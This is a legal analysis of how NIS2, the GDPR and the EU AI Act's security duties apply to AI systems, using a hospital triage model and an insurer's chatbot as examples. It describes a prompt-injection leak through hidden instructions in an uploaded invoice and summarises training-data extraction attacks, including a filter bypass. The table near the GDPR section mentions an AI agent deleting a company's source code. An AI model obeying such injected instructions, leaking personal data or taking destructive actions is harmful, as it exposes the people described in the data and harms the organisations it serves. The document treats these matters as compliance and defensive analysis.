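Article 21 requires measures to protect "network and information systems". Under Article 6, these include any device, or group of connected devices, that processes digital data automatically by following a program. They also include the data that such devices store or process for their own operation, use, protection or maintenance.

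A language model running on a server meets this definition. The server is a device, the software that runs the model is a program, and the patient notes it processes are digital data. The weights and the standing instructions for handling notes are also digital data, stored so that the system can operate. The definition applies even though the model learned its behaviour from examples, because it does not depend on how the program or data was produced.

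The NIS2 Directive states in its recitals that its obligations apply whether an entity maintains its systems itself or outsources the work. A hospital that rents an AI model is therefore still bound by them.

### Does the duty cover a model that is simply wrong?

The measures under Article 21 must follow an "all-hazards approach", so they must address accidents as well as attacks. The recitals mention theft, fire, flood, power failures, system failures and human error. The hospital must therefore prepare for a flood that cuts power to its servers and stops the triage model, as well as for a criminal who shuts the model down.

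The all-hazards approach makes NIS2 broader than NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, but NIS2 does not cover every AI failure. Article 6 defines security as the ability to resist events that may compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. It defines an incident as an event that compromises one of those four properties, and risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident. Organisations must therefore consider a wider range of causes, but only where the effect would be to compromise one of those properties.

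Suppose the triage model is working normally, reads a note about a patient with chest pain, and rates the case as not urgent. The model was available, nobody read the note without permission, and both the note and the model were authentic, so integrity is the only property that might have failed.

A broad reading would count the wrong rating as a loss of integrity, because the hospital's triage service produced false information. The EU Cybersecurity Act, from which NIS2 takes its definition of a cyber threat, gives this reading some support. That definition covers any circumstance that could harm a system's users or other people, such as a patient sent to the back of the queue, whether or not there is an attacker.

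On the narrow reading, integrity means freedom from unwanted alteration, and nobody changed the note, the weights or the rating after the model produced it. It is also awkward to call an ordinary mistake an "event" that compromised the service if the model has made the same kind of mistake in one case out of 200 since the hospital bought it, because that error rate is a property of the product.

The narrow reading fits the directive better, since it keeps the established meaning of integrity and the examples in the recitals all involve something going wrong with a system that was in good order. But a small change in the facts can bring a wrong answer within the duty:

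| What happened | Does Article 21 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A technician loads an old set of instructions, and the model uses last year's urgency categories | Yes: human error has altered the system |
| The supplier updates the model, and the urgency field arrives blank | Yes: a system failure has disrupted the service |
| The model's summary omits a penicillin allergy and replaces the nurse's original note | Arguably: the hospital has lost correct data |
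| The model underrates chest pain in one genuine note out of 200 | Probably not |
| The model underrates the pain of one ethnic group | Probably not |

A hospital that keeps the original notes alongside the model's summaries would avoid the dispute in the third row and give doctors a way to check the summaries. For the last two rows, the hospital has to rely mainly on other law, including the EU AI Act and the rules on medical devices and discrimination. Article 23 separately determines whether it must report any of these failures.

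### The ten measures in a hospital

Article 21(2) lists ten measures that every essential and important entity must take. Suppose a large hospital rents a language model for its emergency department. Nurses enter notes about arriving patients. The model combines these notes with referral letters, writes a short summary and proposes an urgency category, which a nurse confirms or changes. The table gives an example of what each measure could involve for this hospital.

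| Measure | Example for the triage model |
|---|---|
| (a) Risk analysis and security policies | Work out what would happen if the model stopped, leaked notes or obeyed instructions hidden in a letter |
| (b) Incident handling | Decide who may switch the model off at night and where nurses report strange summaries |
| (c) Business continuity | Keep a manual triage procedure and practise it |
| (d) Supply chain security | Examine the AI company's security and contract terms |
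| (e) Security in buying, developing and maintaining systems | Test the model before purchase and after updates, and arrange how to report flaws |
| (f) Assessing whether the measures work | Send the model test letters that contain hidden instructions |
| (g) Cyber hygiene and training | Train nurses to recognise manipulated summaries and not to paste notes into other chatbots |
| (h) Cryptography | Encrypt notes on their way to the supplier and in stored logs |
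| (i) Staff security, access control and asset management | Let the model read only the current patient's notes, and list its instructions in the inventory |
| (j) Strong authentication and secure communications | Require a second proof of identity from anyone who can change the model's instructions |

Several of these measures need little adaptation. The hospital encrypts notes the same way whether it sends them to a model or a laboratory, and a manual procedure works regardless of why the model is unavailable. However, business continuity may need more attention than before. Keeping the old forms is not enough if nurses have relied on the model for two years, because they may be slow at triage without it.

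Measure (e) includes handling vulnerabilities, but the hospital cannot retrain a rented model. If a nurse notices that the model ignores everything after a particular phrase, the hospital can report this to the supplier and filter out the phrase in the meantime.

Measure (f) requires the hospital to judge its test results, but NIS2 sets no passing threshold. Suppose the hospital sends the model 50 test letters containing hidden instructions, and the model follows the instructions in two of them, or 4%. If an attacker sends 30 such letters and each has a 4% chance of success, there is about a 71% chance that at least one succeeds. Under Article 21, the hospital must consider the state of the art, the cost, its exposure, its size, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their effects on society. These factors favour strong safeguards in an emergency department, but they do not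 establish whether 4% is acceptable or whether the hospital should reduce it to 1%.

None of the ten measures mentions AI. Recitals 51 and 89 encourage the use of AI to detect and prevent attacks, but they give no advice on protecting AI systems themselves, such as a hospital's triage model.

### The more detailed rules

The Commission has set out more detailed requirements in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 (Springlex, 2024), which applies to cloud providers, search engines, managed service providers and several other kinds of digital company. It does not apply to hospitals or utilities, although the Commission may adopt similar rules for them. An AI company could therefore have detailed obligations while a hospital has only the general ones in Article 21.

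Under the regulation's annex, a company must grant access according to least privilege and separation of duties, review access rights at planned intervals, and keep an inventory of its assets. It must also document changes to its software and, depending on the risk, test them before they take effect. For an AI company, these changes would naturally include replacing one version of a model with another. But the annex is written for software in general, and the company has to decide what to test. It could confirm that the new version runs and returns answers in the right format without checking whether it is easier to manipulate than the old one.

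ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published technical guidance on the regulation in June 2025. For each requirement, the guidance gives advice, examples of evidence a company could show an authority, and references to matching standards. It is not binding and is addressed to the same digital companies, but a hospital can still use it to decide which records to keep for an inspector.

NIST's profile and overlays could fill some of the gaps on AI. Article 21 requires entities to take account of European and international standards where they apply, but guidance from a US agency is not a European or international standard. The hospital could still cite it as evidence of the state of the art, and an authority would decide how much weight to give it.

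### When the supplier is a large AI company

Article 21(3) requires the hospital to consider the vulnerabilities specific to each direct supplier, the overall quality of its products and its cybersecurity practices, including how securely it develops software. The recitals encourage entities to write security measures into their contracts. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 lists suitable terms, including prompt notice of incidents, a right to audit the supplier or receive audit reports, a duty to deal with vulnerabilities, and the return or deletion of data when the contract ends.

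NIS2 requires the hospital to take appropriate measures, but it does not require the hospital to get a large AI company to agree to these terms. If the company offers only its standard terms, the hospital can study its audit reports and certificates, remove names and addresses from the notes before sending them, and keep the model from changing patient records directly. It could also buy jointly with other hospitals to gain bargaining power. If the remaining risk is still too high, the hospital should choose another supplier or do without the model.

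The word "direct" leaves a gap when a supplier relies on another company's model. Suppose the hospital buys its triage software from a small local company, which rents the model from a large AI company. The hospital must consider the security of the local company, its direct supplier, but the recitals say only that entities "could consider" risks from suppliers further up the chain. Yet the large company processes the notes and decides when to replace the model. A careful hospital would therefore ask the local company which model it uses, where the notes go and how much notice it gets before the model changes.

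Individual hospitals are poorly placed to solve the problem of dependence on a single supplier. If half the emergency departments in a country use the same model, one faulty update could disrupt all of them at once. Article 22 allows national authorities, the Commission and ENISA to assess the risks of a critical supply chain together, as they did for 5G networks. The criteria in the recitals include how much entities rely on a service, whether alternatives exist, and how important an emerging service may become. Widely used AI models could meet all of these criteria. Hospitals must take the results of any such assessment into account when they choose their own security measures.

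### Managers and penalties

Article 20 requires an organisation's management body to approve the cybersecurity measures taken under Article 21 and oversee their implementation. Its members must take training that enables them to identify risks and judge how the organisation handles them. Member states must ensure that management bodies can be held liable if the organisation breaches Article 21. The directive leaves the form of that liability largely to national law, including any special rules for public institutions.

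Suppose the head of the emergency department signs up for the triage model with a credit card, and the hospital's board never hears about it. The board must approve the hospital's security measures, though not every purchase, and those measures should include a procedure for checking new services before staff put patient notes into them. If there was no such procedure, the board approved inadequate measures, and if there was one but everyone ignored it, the board may have failed in its oversight. Board members would struggle to defend themselves by saying they did not understand AI, because the training is supposed to teach them enough to ask the right questions.

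For essential entities, member states must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. For a hospital with a turnover of €300 million, 2% is €6 million, so the €10 million figure applies. An AI company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum of at least €400 million as an essential entity, or €280 million as an important one.

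Member states can decide whether to fine public administration bodies. This exception may not cover a public hospital, because the directive defines such bodies partly by their power to make decisions affecting people's rights in the cross-border movement of persons, goods, services or capital. If a data protection authority has already fined an organisation for the same conduct, the NIS2 authority cannot also fine it, but can still impose other measures.

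Enforcement measures other than fines may matter more to a hospital. An authority can order it to correct a weakness by a deadline, carry out an auditor's recommendations or make the infringement public. If an essential entity still does not comply, the authority can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managing it. An order could, for example, require the hospital to stop the triage model from reading outside letters until it has tested the model against hidden instructions.

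### National laws and the proposed changes

A private hospital's obligations begin when its country's national law takes effect, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline. The table shows when some national laws took effect or were due to. Most of the dates come from *NIS-2*, a presentation by the law firm CMS dated 2 March 2026. The German date comes from Hessel and Schneider, in *Cybersecurity*.

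| Country | Date |
|---|---|
| Croatia | 15 February 2024 |
| Italy | 16 October 2024 |
| Hungary | 3 January 2025 |
| Czechia | 1 November 2025 |
| Germany | 6 December 2025 |
| Sweden | 15 January 2026 |
| Portugal | 3 April 2026 (planned) |
| Austria | 1 October 2026 (planned) |

Two private hospitals using the same triage model, one in Croatia and the other in Austria, could therefore come under NIS2 more than two and a half years apart. Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, written after the Commission proposed amendments in January 2026, noted that some member states had still not implemented the directive.

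The national laws also differ, because NIS2 sets a minimum that member states can exceed. A hospital follows the law of the country where it is established. A cloud provider or search engine follows the law of the country where it mainly makes its cybersecurity decisions, or where its representative is based if it has no establishment in the EU. One country's authority may therefore supervise the hospital while another's supervises its AI supplier, and the two have to cooperate to examine the whole system.

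The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures and alignment*, published on 20 January 2026, would reduce some of these differences and lists simpler rules on jurisdiction among its aims. The European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* describes the proposal as a response to complaints about administrative complexity and overlapping EU laws. It follows the Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, which, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Targeted Amendments to NIS2*, included a single framework for reporting incidents.

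Morrison Foerster expects the January proposal to narrow the scope of NIS2, change how closely authorities supervise different entities and introduce some rules that member states may not make stricter ("maximum harmonisation"). The harmonised rules would help an AI company that sells the same model in 20 countries. The core security duties would hardly change, so the hospital would still have to apply the same ten measures to its triage model and decide for itself what they mean for AI.

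The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to the proposal. Member states would then have to amend their own laws, and some would probably be late, as they were with NIS2. Separately, the Commission must review the directive by 17 October 2027, including whether it covers the right sectors and types of entity. The Commission could use that review to state whether the directive covers companies that sell access to AI models.

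## How the GDPR's security duties apply to AI systems

The GDPR applies to an AI system whenever the system handles personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Unlike NIS2, the GDPR applies regardless of an organisation's size or sector, so a 30-person company that runs triage software for hospitals must keep the patients' notes secure even if NIS2 does not cover the company. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and one that handles the data on a controller's behalf is a processor. When a hospital sends notes to a rented language model, the hospital is normally the controller and the AI company the processor.

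### What makes security "appropriate"

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to secure personal data. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, how they use the data, and the likelihood and severity of the risk to the rights and freedoms of the people the data describes, rather than the risk to the organisation. The article gives examples, such as encryption and regular testing, but sets no minimum strength for any of them.

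The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained how to judge such measures in case C-340/21, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). According to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), this was the Court's first judgment specifically on the subject. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and data on more than 6 million people was on the internet. Several hundred of them sued, including a woman who asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. A Sofia court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU to interpret the GDPR.

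The CJEU held that a breach does not by itself prove that the controller's security measures were inadequate. Article 32 calls for security appropriate to the risk, so it requires organisations to manage the risk of breaches, not eliminate it. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The Court reasoned that if the burden of proof fell on the people whose data had leaked, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect.

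National courts must judge an organisation's security measures in two stages. They first identify the risks of a breach and the possible consequences for people, and then decide whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. They must examine the measures themselves, how the organisation applied them and their practical effect. An expert's report may help, but a court cannot treat one as always necessary or as sufficient by itself.

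An organisation can still owe compensation when outsiders carried out the attack, unless it proves that no failure of its own caused the damage. The CJEU's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), adds that fear of misuse can count as damage. If all 6 million people had received €510 each, the agency would have owed more than €3 billion.

### A chatbot that leaks customers' data

Suppose an insurer's chatbot answers customers' questions about their claims and reads the documents they upload. An attacker uploads a repair invoice with hidden instructions to list other customers' recent injury claims, and the chatbot lists them. One of those customers sues the insurer.

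In the first stage, the court would probably find the risk high because the files describe injuries, anyone with an account can upload a document, and prompt injection is a well-known attack. In the second stage, the insurer could point out that nobody knows how to make a language model immune to hidden instructions. This is a good argument up to a point, because Article 32 does not require impossible measures.

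But the insurer could have prevented this leak without an immune model by having an ordinary program fetch only the logged-in customer's claims, so that the model never received anyone else's. This safeguard is old and inexpensive. If the insurer instead gave the model the whole claims database and relied on a written instruction not to reveal other people's files, it would struggle to show that its measures were appropriate.

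Because the insurer bears the burden of proof, it would want records to show the court when it tested the chatbot with malicious documents, how often the attack succeeded and what the insurer changed afterwards. A policy requiring such tests would not help much if nobody had carried them out. Adherence to an approved code of conduct or certification scheme can count in the insurer's favour, but under Article 32 it is only one element of the proof.

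Suppose the court also finds that the insurer had failed to encrypt its backup tapes. The insurer could still avoid liability for that failure, because encrypted tapes would not have stopped the chatbot from revealing the claims. It could not use the same defence for giving the model too much access.

The insurer also has to protect the copies that the chatbot creates. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that prompts, uploaded documents, retrieved text and conversation logs can all contain sensitive data, even if nobody trains a model on them. If the AI supplier keeps logs for a year, an attacker who breaks into its systems could find a year of injury claims. As a processor, the supplier has its own security duty under Article 32. The insurer can also reduce the risk by removing names or having the logs deleted sooner.

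Article 32 covers accidental disclosure as well as attacks. If the chatbot confused two customers with the same name and sent one the other's medical report, the insurer would have to justify its measures as it would after an attack. Article 32 therefore applies to this safety failure, but only because the failure exposes personal data.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

An insurer's claims database clearly contains personal data, but it is less clear whether a model trained on those claims does. If it does, the insurer has to secure the model's weights under Article 32 and may have to handle requests to erase someone's data from the model.

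The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology.

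Some models fail this test by design, such as one trained on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. For others, the EDPB lists evidence a company could offer. The company could show that it excluded unsuitable sources, removed unnecessary personal data, or used differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect the model. It could also show that the model withstood attempts to extract data, but this shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If the company cannot substantiate its claim, the authority may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

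Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view earlier that year in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), arguing that language models do not store personal data. Before training, a program divides text into tokens, short fragments that it converts to numbers. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in other words. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reflect how often fragments follow one another in different contexts. According to the Hamburg authority, these parameters describe patterns of language and not a particular Mia Müller. The authority also argued that extracting training data usually takes a targeted attack, which may require disproportionate effort or be illegal, and that the CJEU disregards such means when deciding whether someone is identifiable.

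The argument about tokens is the weaker of the two. An ordinary text file also stores a name as numbers that mean nothing individually, and it can still contain personal data. Hamburg's answer is that a file reproduces the text exactly, while no key can restore a model's whole training set. But a model can expose personal data without reproducing the whole set, for example by reliably completing a sentence with a woman's real phone number.

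The argument about effort is stronger because it depends on facts. If extracting personal data took a research team months and produced nothing certain, Hamburg's conclusion would be right for most models even under the EDPB's test. Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI, 2025) has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word, and several experiments show that this happens easily.

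### What extraction experiments found

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made ChatGPT reveal training data by asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). After several hundred repetitions, it began to produce other text, which was mostly nonsense but included a small amount copied directly from its training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which summarises the work, reports that the attack made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times more often than in normal use. Training the model to behave as a helpful assistant had not removed what it had memorised.

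More recently, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested whether the Pythia models reproduce personal data from their training data, which is public. They searched that data for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, then checked 1,750 results by hand and kept the 483 that were genuine. For each one, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the preceding text and let it continue with its most likely words. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model completed nearly 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers.

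These figures may overstate memorisation, because the preceding text can reveal the answer. A model given "Contact Anna Berg at the University of Oslo" might guess her email address without having seen it in training. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 32 languages, using three models with public training data. They scored each prompt by how much of the answer it contained. For example, a prompt that includes "anna.berg" supplies 9 of the 16 characters in "anna.berg@uni.se", a score of about 0.56.

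Luo and colleagues' largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed only 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. For the email addresses it got right, the prompt had supplied an average of 90% of the answer, compared with 50% for those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical fax number. When the researchers counted only prompts that revealed little of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. They concluded that most of the leakage found in earlier studies was guesswork based on such clues.

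The two studies used different models and training data, so they do not directly contradict each other. Repetition may explain part of the gap, because models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes this point and cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, depending on the model and the method.

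A third experiment gave the model no names. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-J-6B, a model with public weights, on 5,000 prompts containing only an email header with the "From", "To" and "Subject" fields left blank. On average, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that appeared in the model's training data, which included emails from the energy company Enron. The attack took no special skill. Some of the addresses may have been lucky guesses, because a company's addresses usually follow a pattern.

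Researchers can separate guesses from memory by comparing the model's performance on text it was trained on with its performance on similar text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) illustrates why this comparison is needed, by showing that a model can reproduce text it was never trained on. Using the same method, Llama 2 13B could reproduce both a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that a basketball player made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended.

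The law may treat a model as containing personal data even when scientists would not say that it had memorised any. The EDPB includes personal data that a model infers statistically from its training data, even if the inference is inaccurate. However, if the model guesses equally well for people who were not in the training data, it is hard to argue that it contains data about any of them.

Together, the experiments support the EDPB's case-by-case approach better than Hamburg's general rule. Using a blank header does not take disproportionate effort. Low average rates do not prove that a model is anonymous, because the EDPB's test applies to each person. If a model had memorised the contact details of one in 10,000 of the 10 million people described in its training data, it would contain the details of 1,000 people.

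But all three experiments on personal data used fairly small models with public training data. The companies behind the most widely used models keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot easily check whether an address that a model produces comes from that data or is invented. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes research that extracted large parts of copyrighted books almost word for word from models in commercial use, which is evidence that commercial safeguards do not remove memorised text. This result may not carry over to personal data, because popular books appear online many times and a private person's phone number may appear only once. An authority that wants to know whether a commercial model is anonymous therefore depends heavily on the developer's own tests.

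### Access, erasure and stolen weights

The answer affects what people can demand from an AI company and what the company must protect. The table compares these rights and duties for a model that fails the EDPB's test with those under Hamburg's view.

| Situation | Model that fails the EDPB's test | Hamburg's view |
|---|---|---|
| A person asks what data the company holds on them | The answer should cover the model as well as prompts, outputs and logs | The answer covers prompts, outputs and logs |
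| A person asks the company to erase their data | The request can extend to the model | The request extends only to inputs and outputs |
| A thief copies the weights | The company has lost personal data | The company has lost a trade secret, but no personal data |
| A hospital uses a model that its developer trained unlawfully | The hospital should have checked how the developer made the model | The developer's violation does not affect the hospital |

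A company cannot search a model's weights for a name as it would search a database. It can prompt the model about a person, but the answer may mix memorised facts with invented ones. Erasing the person's data is even harder. The most reliable method is to remove the data from the training set and retrain the model, which can be too expensive to do for each request. The company can instead adjust the weights to make the data less likely to appear in the model's answers, or filter it out of them.

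Neither shortcut proves that the data is gone. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which a filter blocked every exact copy of training text, but researchers still obtained the memorised information by asking for the text in a slightly different style. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the filter. A company that publishes its weights therefore cannot rely on a filter to satisfy an erasure request that extends to the model.

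Suppose a hospital trains a model on 200,000 patient letters and lets only its own doctors use it, with a filter that removes names from its output. The EDPB accepts that an internal model may need less testing than a public one, because fewer people can attack it. But it expects companies to consider the risk that someone could access the model directly or that it could be disclosed unintentionally. If a thief could extract patients' details from the model's weights, the hospital should protect the weights about as well as the letters. Stealing the weights could then be a personal data breach even if the letters remained safe.

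The EDPB expects organisations that use someone else's model to make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it unlawfully, in more detail if their own use is riskier. They should ask where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation, but they do not have to repeat the developer's whole assessment. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later use.

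### Duties that go beyond security

Article 5 sets out principles that apply to all use of personal data, including accuracy as well as security. The accuracy principle requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. It can apply even if a system is perfectly secure, and it does not depend on whether the model stores personal data. Hamburg agrees that a model's output can be personal data, as in its example of a chatbot stating that Mia Müller has lied.

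The privacy organisation noyb has used the GDPR's accuracy principle against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. In March 2025 it complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. OpenAI could filter statements about the man, but the model might still produce the story in other words. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes may make users more careful, but it doesn't correct false statements about him.

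Article 5 also requires fairness. According to the EDPB, this rules out using personal data in ways that are unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. An employer whose screening model rejects more applicants from one ethnic group could therefore violate the GDPR without any security failure.

Article 25, on data protection by design, requires controllers to build these principles into a system from the start. For the hospital's triage model, this could mean removing names and addresses from the notes by default. Because Article 25 covers all the principles, it can also support design choices that improve accuracy, such as keeping the original notes.

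Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them. Large-scale use of health data always requires an assessment, so a large hospital would need one for its triage model. The assessment should cover more than leaks, because rights and freedoms include freedom from discrimination. Article 35 therefore gives the hospital a reason to check whether the model underrates some patients' pain, which NIS2 probably doesn't do. But the hospital carries out the assessment itself, and Article 35 doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

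Article 22 limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A model that automatically rejects job applications would normally fall under Article 22. A triage model whose ratings a nurse confirms or changes would normally not, provided the nurse really considers each case. If nurses accept every rating within two seconds, the decision is arguably still automated. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

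These duties cover many safety failures, but only those that involve personal data:

| Failure | Does the GDPR address it? |
|---|---|
| The insurer's chatbot reveals another customer's injury claim | Yes, through Article 32 |
| A chatbot invents a murder conviction for a real person | Yes, through accuracy |
| A screening model rejects more applicants from one ethnic group | Yes, through fairness and Articles 22 and 35 |
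| A triage model underrates one patient's chest pain | Partly, through accuracy and Article 35, although a wrong prediction is not clearly "inaccurate data" |
| A chatbot explains how to make a bomb | No, although the user's question may be personal data |
| A law firm's AI system invents a court case between fictional companies | No |
| A power company's model shuts down the wrong part of the grid | No |
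| An AI agent deletes a company's source code | Normally not |

The GDPR protects people in relation to data about them, so its coverage does not depend on the amount of harm. A chatbot that gets one person's birthday wrong can breach it, while a model that cuts off power to a million homes may not. The power company's obligations in that case would come from NIS2 and other laws.

### Enforcement against AI companies

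Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, brought the best-known case. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, but continued its investigation. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

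According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach, failing to show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models, informing people inadequately, and having no system to check users' ages. It also accused OpenAI of not running an information campaign the Garante had previously ordered. The judgment lists no alleged violation of Article 32, although the investigation began with a leak. The Garante's decision would therefore have given little guidance on what counts as appropriate security for a chatbot, even if it had been upheld.

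On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, a company with its main establishment in one EU country deals with that country's authority on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. In February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment.

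The court rejected the Garante's argument that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion to hold that an open case must move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made a final decision. The Garante decided about nine months too late. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the other European authorities that had opened investigations had passed their files to Ireland.

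The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rules on training, transparency or breaches, so the judgment does not decide whether the company complied with them. Those matters now fall to the Irish authority. The Garante's notice on its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the decision's removal from its website as temporary.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls this the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch. That is too broad if it includes chatbots generally, since the Garante also fined Luka, developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined another AI company, Clearview AI, €30.5 million over its database of faces. These cases mainly concerned the legal basis for using people's data and what the companies told those people, not resistance to attacks on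 a model.

Only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to EDPB figures cited by PPC Land. For an AI company, the risk of a customer lawsuit may be a more immediate reason to keep good security records than the risk of a fine, because the company bears the burden of proof in court whether or not an authority has investigated it.

### Changes proposed in the Digital Omnibus

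The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily be personal just because someone could identify a person from it. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the aim was to exempt pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, and help AI companies train on it. The change could also have affected models themselves. A hospital that downloaded a model and could not extract anyone's details from it could have argued that the weights were not personal data in its hands, even if a skilled attacker could extract those details.

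The member states rejected this change and kept the existing definition in their negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026 and announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had also opposed the narrower definition. The Council would instead add rules on pseudonymisation, with the EDPB providing technical and legal advice.

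The Council would let companies train AI systems on personal data without consent or pseudonymisation if they have a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that already exists in Article 6. People would keep the right to object. This would be a fairly small change, because the EDPB already accepts that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest if they show that the interest is lawful and real, that they need the data to pursue it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. The Council's text would make the legal basis more certain, but the right to object may be hard to use. People often don't know that a developer has copied their data from a website, and an objection that arrives after training raises the same difficulties as an erasure request.

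The Council would also allow companies to use sensitive data, such as health information, for AI training and biometric verification, subject to new safeguards. If developers train on more medical data, securing the resulting weights becomes more important, because models can memorise training data and a leaked diagnosis can do more harm than a leaked email address.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position, but Rudl reports that it should do so in February 2027. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission can then negotiate a final text. The current rules on AI training and personal data continue to apply until a new law takes effect.

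## How the EU AI Act's security rules fit with NIS2 and the GDPR

NIS2 regulates organisations and the GDPR regulates the use of personal data, but the EU AI Act regulates AI systems largely as products. Most of its security duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer. For example, a hospital that rents a triage model is a deployer. Under NIS2, the hospital must judge for itself whether the model is secure enough, whereas under the AI Act, the provider must build the model to certain requirements before offering it.

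### What Article 15 adds

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). These systems include AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III).

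The accuracy requirement covers failures that NIS2 probably does not, such as a triage model underrating chest pain in one genuine note out of 200. The provider must declare the model's accuracy in the instructions for use, so the hospital can compare products before buying. But Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, and an average can hide much worse results for one group. A model that is right for 98% of patients overall could be right for only 90% of an ethnic group that makes up 5% of them. The Act deals with bias mainly in Article 10, which requires providers to check their data for it.

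Robustness means coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images from those a model learned from. The model may make more mistakes even though nobody has attacked it. Providers must make systems "as resilient as possible" to such problems. If a system keeps learning after its sale, they must also limit feedback loops, in which its biased results influence what it learns next.

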